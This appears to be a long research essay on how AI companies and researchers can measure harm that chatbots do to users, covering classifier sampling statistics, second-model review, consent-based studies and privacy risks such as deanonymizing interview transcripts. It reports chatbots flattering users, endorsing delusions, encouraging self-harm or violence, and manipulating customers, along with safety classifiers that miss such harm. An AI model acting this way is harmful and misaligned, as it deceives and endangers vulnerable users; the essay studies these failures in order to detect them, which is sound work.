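OpenAI checks the assistant's side of the conversation with classifiers that automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. But in 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that these classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a reply was, and that the model's own safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It gave the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might have taken this as play and encouraged it by asking curious questions, none of which would look like something to block on its own.

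The remedy is to flag the assistant's behaviour directly, for example by asking whether it advised the user to stop a prescribed treatment or to hide something from people who might help. Reviewers would also need an outcome for "the assistant was at fault", because their other options all concern the user. This outcome would send the case to the people who train the model and leave the user's account alone.

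*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI has people read users' ordinary ChatGPT conversations, including some with sensitive personal information, to improve its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the company has hired hundreds of contractors, who mark down faults such as sycophancy and a patronising tone. This work is separate from safety review and aims to improve replies, so a warm, fluent but dangerous answer might score well.

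### Reading what nobody flagged

Reviewers can learn how many flags are wrong by reading the flagged conversations. They also have to read a random sample of unflagged conversations to learn how many harms the flags miss.

The two groups need different weights because reviewers read a much larger share of the flagged conversations. Suppose that conversation $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of selection for reading. Each harmful conversation that a reviewer finds then stands for $1/\pi_i$ conversations, and the estimated total is

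$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i\ \text{harmful}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

If staff read one in four flagged conversations and one in a thousand of the rest, each harmful conversation they find counts as four if it was flagged and a thousand if it wasn't.

The classifier from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90%, flagged 1,683 of a million conversations. Of these, 684 were harmful, and it missed another 76 harmful ones. Suppose staff read every flagged conversation and 13,000 of the other 998,317, chosen at random. They should expect to find about one of the missed cases. Because they read about one in 77 of the unflagged conversations, they would count that case as 77 and estimate that the classifier catches $684/(684+77)$, or 90%, of harmful conversations.

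That is the right answer, but it rests on a single conversation. With one case found, the 95% range for the number missed is about 2 to 430. After reading 13,000 private conversations, the company would know only that its classifier catches between 62% and nearly all of the harm.

Staff can do better by reading more of the conversations where they expect missed cases. Suppose the classifier scored 20,000 of the unflagged conversations just below its threshold, and these contain 60 of the 76 missed cases. If staff read 2,000 of them at random, they should find about six cases. Each represents ten, which gives a decent estimate of 60 from a fraction of the reading.

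If staff read 2,000 of the other 978,317 conversations and find nothing, those 978,317 could still include nearly 1,500 harmful ones. Reading near misses reveals harms that the classifier almost recognised. But a new kind of manipulation, such as the assistant talking customers out of their trips in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, could score as ordinary.

### What finding nothing proves

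The figure of nearly 1,500 comes from a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If a harm occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, the chance that $n$ random conversations contain no case is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with finding nothing, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

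The table applies this to the service in the first invented example, which handles ten million conversations a week, with an assumed reading time of three minutes per conversation.

| Random conversations read, none harmful | Highest plausible rate | Harmful conversations per week at that rate | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,950 | 0.076%, the rate of severe reality distortion potential | 7,600 | about 200 hours |
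| 10,000 | 0.03%, the rate in the medication example | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 15,000 hours |

So a report that staff read a thousand conversations and found no manipulation provides almost no reassurance. Even in the last row of the table, there could still be 100 harmful conversations a week.

The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every case. If readers notice only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$, and they would need to read about 7,900 conversations without finding a case to reach 0.076%. Three minutes may be more than enough for a question about spreadsheets, but it is far too short for an exchange of hundreds of messages, where gradual manipulation is most likely.

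Tom's Hardware puts the contractors' pay at over $50 an hour. At $50, the 15,000 hours in the last row would cost $750,000, which a large AI company could afford. The main obstacle is privacy, because strangers would read 300,000 private conversations, nearly all of them harmless, to put an upper limit on a harm that might not exist.

Anthropic's current rules also seem to rule out human review of random unflagged conversations from consumer accounts, since these are neither feedback nor suspected violations. OpenAI could presumably add a random sample and a question about harm to the reading its contractors already do. I would be wary of counting that in its favour, though, because one reviewer doubted that most users know people read their chats.

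### The cost of looking for vulnerable people

To look for manipulation of vulnerable users, a company first has to use a classifier to label people who seem psychotic, suicidal or isolated, often based on remarks they never meant as disclosures. Those labels are health information even if nobody reads the conversations.

At the rate of severe vulnerability that Sharma and colleagues measured, the service with ten million conversations a week would label about 33,000 of them, and the assistant may have behaved well in most of these. A list of the people in the labeled conversations would also be valuable to anyone who wanted to exploit them. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, most of the models pushed a worse deal harder when customers disclosed distress.

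Labels can still help the people they describe. OpenAI tested short summaries that carry safety-related context into later conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes about a person's state of mind.

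How long a company keeps such records also matters. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* limits storage to two years for conversations that its systems flag as breaking the Usage Policy and seven years for the safety scores. When a user deletes an ordinary conversation, Anthropic removes it within 30 days. These rules help a company pursue abusers, but they can hide harm to users, because someone who deletes an embarrassing conversation about their medication may also delete the only evidence of what the assistant told them. Keeping the conversation against their wishes would be worse, but a company could keep an anonymous count of such cases.

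One way to reduce the intrusion is to classify the assistant's replies instead of the user's condition. A classifier doesn't need to guess a user's diagnosis to check whether the assistant advised them to stop a prescribed treatment. This works for advice that is dangerous for almost anyone, but less well for flattery, because the company can't judge the harm without judging the person.

Human review also exposes harmless conversations that were flagged by mistake. If staff read every conversation flagged in the earlier calculation, they would open about a thousand harmless ones per million, and people who suspect this may stop confiding in the assistant.

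### A second check by a model

A company can have another model check flagged conversations before staff read them. Suppose a stronger model rereads the 1,683 flagged conversations, keeps 95% of the harmful ones and rejects 95% of the harmless ones. Staff then receive about 650 harmful conversations and 50 harmless ones. The share of correct flags rises from 41% to 93%, and the number of people exposed by mistake falls from 999 to about 50. The second check also rejects about 34 harmful conversations, which lowers overall sensitivity from 90% to about 86%, but the trade-off seems well worthwhile.

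The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes. If both mistake fiction about delusions for real delusions, the second might pass half of the harmless conversations on to staff, and then only 57% of what staff read would be harmful. Both models can also miss the same harm, such as the steering away from bookings that the judge model failed to catch in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

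Checking the second model takes little reading. It rejects 983 conversations, of which 34 are harmful, so a random sample of 100 should contain three or four harmful ones. If a reviewer finds ten, the model is discarding far too many harmful conversations. Checking the unflagged conversations takes much more reading, because only about one in 13,000 is a missed case.

Better filtering helps users more than it helps reviewers. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports OpenAI's early results for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones, and the images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers would therefore see fewer harmless images but about the same amount of abuse.

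The same would happen with conversations. After the second check, nearly every conversation a reviewer opens involves a person in trouble whose situation the assistant may have made worse. A company can limit reviewers' hours, rotate staff and pay for counselling. It can also let reviewers start with a model's summary and open the transcript only when the summary doesn't settle the question, which also protects the user's privacy. But the summary might omit a detail like the pills, so reviewers should still read a random sample of full transcripts.

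## Deeper study with consent

Even a reviewer who reads the full transcript usually can't tell whether the user stopped taking the pills, and has no way to ask. Researchers who have the user's permission can ask, and they can also read the user's earlier and later conversations. Because the user has accepted a loss of privacy, the researchers can study that one person without a minimum group size.

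Consent therefore fills gaps that the other methods leave. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, but a study with consent can follow one person for months and find out whether a belief lasted, or a marriage ended. It can take several forms:

| Form | What researchers get | What they still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Donated chat logs | Some or all of a person's conversations | Life outside the chat, unless they also ask about it |
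| Survey linked to logs | A person's answers beside their actual use | People who ignore the survey |
| Randomised trial | A fair comparison between versions of an assistant | Slow effects, and effects on very few people |
| Interviews | The person's own account of what happened | Whatever the person forgot or never noticed |
| Opt-in feedback | One conversation that the user chose to send | What happened before and after, and harms the user enjoyed |

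### The OpenAI and MIT study

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined several of these forms to study emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) focuses on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the assistant aloud. It compares a random group of voice users with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

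For this part of the study, automated classifiers searched more than three million conversations for 25 emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or the assistant's use of pet names. Nobody read the conversations. The researchers linked the results to internal account identifiers to follow each person over three months, then focused on about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English. Most of these users triggered most classifiers in under 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

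For most power users, the rate of these cues stayed flat or fell over time, but for a small group it rose. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell why, because they knew too little about the users to separate the assistant's influence from events in their lives. Asking the users would have helped.

The researchers surveyed ChatGPT users through a pop-up, and 4,076 people responded. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional cues in their conversations. But only about 400 respondents mostly used English, and they had all chosen to respond.

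The researchers also ran a trial with informed consent. They recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts, and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or topics of their choice. The 981 who finished earned $100 each. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on the trial and covers more than 300,000 messages.

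On average, participants ended the month less lonely but socialising less. There was no group without a chatbot, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. For the same amount of use, people with a voice assistant were less lonely and less dependent on it than people using text. The people who used ChatGPT most ended up socialising less and depending on it more, but they chose their own hours, so heavy use may have been a symptom rather than a cause. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was weak, at −0.22.

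Phang and colleagues recommend that future studies focus on the heaviest users, because an average across the platform would hide effects on so few people. They didn't directly study vulnerable users, and their trial was too small to reliably include them by chance. At the 0.07% weekly rate that OpenAI later published for signs of psychosis or mania, a random group of 981 users has about an even chance of including nobody affected. The results may also miss people who were doing badly, if they were more likely to be among the 1,558 who didn't finish.

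### Chat logs from people who reported delusions

A Stanford-led team instead began with people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the conversations of 19 such people, who came through a public survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed in this way. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

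The team wrote a list of 28 behaviours and had a language model label every message. On a test set of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 77.9% of the time. For the most serious labels, suicidal and violent thoughts, two of the researchers read every message the model had marked. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent, so the model's count of violent messages was 62% higher than the confirmed count.

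The chatbots flattered users in more than 70% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. When users sent suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or enabled self-harm 9.9% of the time. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 33.3% and 17%, and doesn't explain the difference.

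The whole histories were essential because the median conversation had 14 messages, while the average participant had exchanged about 20,600. One participant pasted the same ritual text into conversation after conversation to bring back the same personality. Another began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A reviewer who read only one of this participant's early conversations would have seen an ordinary writer, and a reviewer who read only a late one could easily have mistaken it for role-play.

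*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used the same kind of logs to study how chatbots and users influenced each other. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the conversations far better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This is some evidence that chatbots don't just follow users' lead, although the data come from people with severe cases and can't rule out outside causes.

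Donated logs can also be reused after the first study ends. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 participants to newer models and judged the replies. The newer models endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots had. Part of that improvement came from choosing excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o's rate of delusional replies fell from 86.2% to 50.3% on a second attempt. More history made the models worse, and adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

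Nineteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion. The chatbots may flatter people nearly as often when no harm follows, so the results describe these cases but don't show which behaviours are dangerous.

### Other donated histories

Researchers can collect logs without the company's cooperation, because users can export their own ChatGPT histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gathered the histories of 300 people, who obtained them under the GDPR's right of access. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) drew on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, some going back to December 2022. A dataset like this could reveal advice to stop a prescribed treatment, even if there were too few cases to meet Clio's minimum.

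When people pick individual conversations to share, the sample is less representative of their ordinary use. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used 553 transcripts donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, and warns of this problem. The researchers kept only 145 after removing very short transcripts and role-play unconnected with the user's real life. A full export leaves people less room to choose what they share, though they can presumably delete embarrassing conversations before requesting it.

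These studies are independent of the company, a considerable advantage, but they are small. In any given week, about one of the 1,252 people in the health study would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania. Histories that cover several years should include more people who have had an episode.

### Finding thirty affected people

Suppose researchers want 30 people with signs of psychosis or mania. If they recruit users at random and a share $p$ of users is affected, they should expect to need

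$$n = \frac{30}{p} = \frac{30}{0.0007} \approx 43{,}000$$

volunteers. That gives 30 on average. For a 95% chance of at least 30, they would need about 56,500. Paying 43,000 people $100 each, as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, would cost $4.3 million, or about $143,000 for each affected person. An AI company could afford this, but few universities could.

The calculation also assumes that everyone consents. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 recruits, or 27%, finished the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. At that rate, the researchers would have to approach about 161,000 people. Those recruits were also experienced survey-takers, and people in a crisis would probably be harder to persuade.

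*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figure also doesn't distinguish psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI. If the assistant contributed to one case in ten, a study would need about 430,000 randomly chosen volunteers to find 30 such cases.

Researchers can find many more affected people by recruiting where the harm is more common. Suppose, for illustration, that the heaviest 1% of users include 20% of the affected people. The rate in that group is then 1.4%, so 2,100 volunteers from it should include about 30 affected people. Because researchers know the group is 1% of all users, they can scale its results correctly. They would still need a random sample of everyone else to account for the other 80% of cases.

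### Support groups and triggered invitations

Researchers can recruit 30 affected people through a support group almost at once, but they can't tell from the group how many others there are. The 19 people in the Stanford-led study could be most of the severe cases in the world or a tiny fraction of them. Support groups also attract people who have realised, or whose relatives have realised, that something went wrong.

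Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, give a rough idea of how much that matters. They analysed 185 reports to the Human Line Project, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, friends and partners. Loss of insight, meaning a person doesn't recognise their beliefs as a symptom, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the second-hand reports. Someone who had lost insight would be unlikely to report it, though relatives may also write in mainly about the worst cases.

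The reports contain outcomes that a transcript seldom shows. A third described a relationship breaking down, 16.8% described a lost job, and four reports described a death by suicide. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 55.1% of the reports, but these came from people who contacted a support group, so the figure is not the rate among chatbot users. Among reports that gave a date, most of the harms began between April and September 2025. OpenAI admitted in April that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, but Morrin and colleagues caution that the cluster of dates may just reflect growing use.

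This kind of evidence is most useful for helping a company decide what to count, because people in a support group can name a harm that no analyst has thought of.

The company could also use a classifier to flag conversations, then ask those users to take part instead of sending their transcripts to a reviewer. Nobody seems to have published a study like this. The pop-up survey by Phang and colleagues came closest, but it targeted heavy use, not signs of harm.

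The classifier in the earlier example flagged 1,683 conversations in a million, and 41% of its flags were correct. If each flag belonged to a different person and one in ten accepted an invitation, the company could invite about 740 people and expect 74 to agree, about 30 of whom would really be affected. The classifier would have to scan about 440,000 conversations to find the 740 people, but the researchers would read the histories of only the 74 who agreed.

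Unlike a support group, the company would know how many conversations it had scanned and how many people it had asked. It still wouldn't know how many of the 666 people who declined had been harmed. The share of invited people who were harmed could be anywhere from 4%, if none of those who declined had been, to 94%, if all of them had. People whose conversations the classifier missed would never get an invitation. The study could improve the company's estimate of how often the harm occurs, but only to the extent that the people who accepted resemble those who declined.

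An invitation can also cause harm. A message saying that the company's systems had noticed signs of distress would confirm the fears of someone who believes they are being watched. In Morrin and colleagues' data, 34.3% of the reports with clear delusions involved persecution. The company could send the same neutral invitation to an equal number of randomly chosen users. Recipients could then infer little from getting one, and the researchers would gain a comparison group.

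### Who can agree, and to what

Consent means little if the person can't understand or weigh what they are agreeing to. Someone in a delusional episode might refuse out of suspicion, or agree eagerly for a reason that is part of the illness. Two of the 19 people in the Stanford-led study felt they needed to share their supposed discoveries with authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. Someone like that might donate their logs to try to prove that the chatbot is conscious.

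Researchers could wait to ask for consent until people recover, but they would then miss anyone who doesn't. Moore and colleagues accepted logs from relatives as well as users, and one of the 19 people whose logs they studied had died by suicide. When someone has died, a relative's permission may be the best available, but it isn't the same as the person's own consent. Researchers could ask living users for permission to store their logs, then ask again before anyone reads them, once a clinician thinks the person is able to decide.

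Consent is also difficult to get for teenagers. Thirteen of the 185 reports concerned people under 18, and 12 of those came from the young people themselves. Researchers would normally need a parent's permission, but a teenager who confided in a chatbot may have done so to keep something from a parent.

A donor also can't consent for the other people in the logs. The man in the medication example wrote about his sister, and may have mentioned her illnesses and what she said in an argument. A cluster summary would leave her out, but a donated log contains everything he typed. Removing her name protects her from strangers, but a cousin who reads a published excerpt could probably still recognize her.

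The benchmark built from the Stanford-led logs shows how hard it is to remove such details. After software had replaced names, eight researchers checked excerpts of up to 20 messages by hand. They couldn't reliably anonymise the longer versions, so they didn't release them. Outside researchers therefore can't check the result that matters most for gradual manipulation, which is that the models behaved worse when given the longer histories.

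People may also consent to one study and have their data used in another. For *AI-Assisted Submissions*, researchers asked the 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories for their records from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and then linked the two datasets. Participants had agreed to each collection, but the second consent form didn't specifically mention linking the two datasets.

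Participants should be able to withdraw their data later, especially if they agreed to share it during a bad time. Researchers can delete the data if they hold the only copy and know whose it is. Morrin and colleagues received reports without contact details, which protected the people in them but meant that the team couldn't ask how they were doing later and presumably couldn't find a particular person's report to delete it. Once a dataset is public, other people have copies and withdrawal is practically impossible.

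### The released Anthropic interviews

Anthropic ran into several of these problems with the 1,250 interviews it published in December 2025, which an AI interviewer had conducted. The participants included 125 scientists, and Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (January 2026) describes how she matched some of them to their work.

A language model first picked out the 24 interviews that discussed published research. Li then had an AI agent search the web for publications that fitted each description and rate its confidence in every match. She checked the seven best matches by hand and accepted six, which is a quarter of the 24 interviews and about 5% of the scientists. Some of the six were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the scientist. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

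In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) later tried a simpler attack on 33 of the scientists. They judged that their agent identified nine correctly and two incorrectly. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22. Neither team had a list of the real names, so the true success rate is uncertain.

Li worried about what the identified scientists had disclosed. Some doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. She told Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down and asking participants for consent again.

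Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description and had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

This is a reasonable defence only if participants understood the risk. Some were assured that their answers wouldn't be personally attributed to them, which suggests they didn't. It is also hard for anyone to know which details are identifying. In several of Li's cases, no single answer identified the scientist, but the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out enough details to do so.

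Under its current privacy policy for such studies, Anthropic collects associated account data as well as participants' answers. It may combine that data with other account data for aggregated analysis, and may share participants' responses with outside researchers or journalists. The policy lists consent, scientific research and the company's legitimate interests as legal grounds for research, so Anthropic doesn't rely on participants' consent alone.

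Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish their work. Most people who confide in an assistant during a crisis haven't published anything comparable, but some of the people in the Stanford-led study had already appeared in news stories, and a reader could match a distinctive excerpt to an article. Ordinary chat histories can also reveal a person's background. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 donors and removed every message that their filter flagged as a demographic self-description. A language model then guessed each person's background from the remaining messages, scoring 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect.

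These guesses narrow the search without naming anyone, and they are often wrong. The model identified half of the women as men and did not place anyone aged 45 or over in the right age group. An intruder who trusted its guesses might attribute a participant's delusions to someone who never took part in the study and so had no chance to refuse.

Researchers could reduce these risks by asking separately for permission to read the logs and permission to publish from them. They could keep the logs in a secure research room and publish an excerpt only if the donor approves it. Someone who agreed during a bad month to let researchers read their conversations could still refuse publication after recovering.
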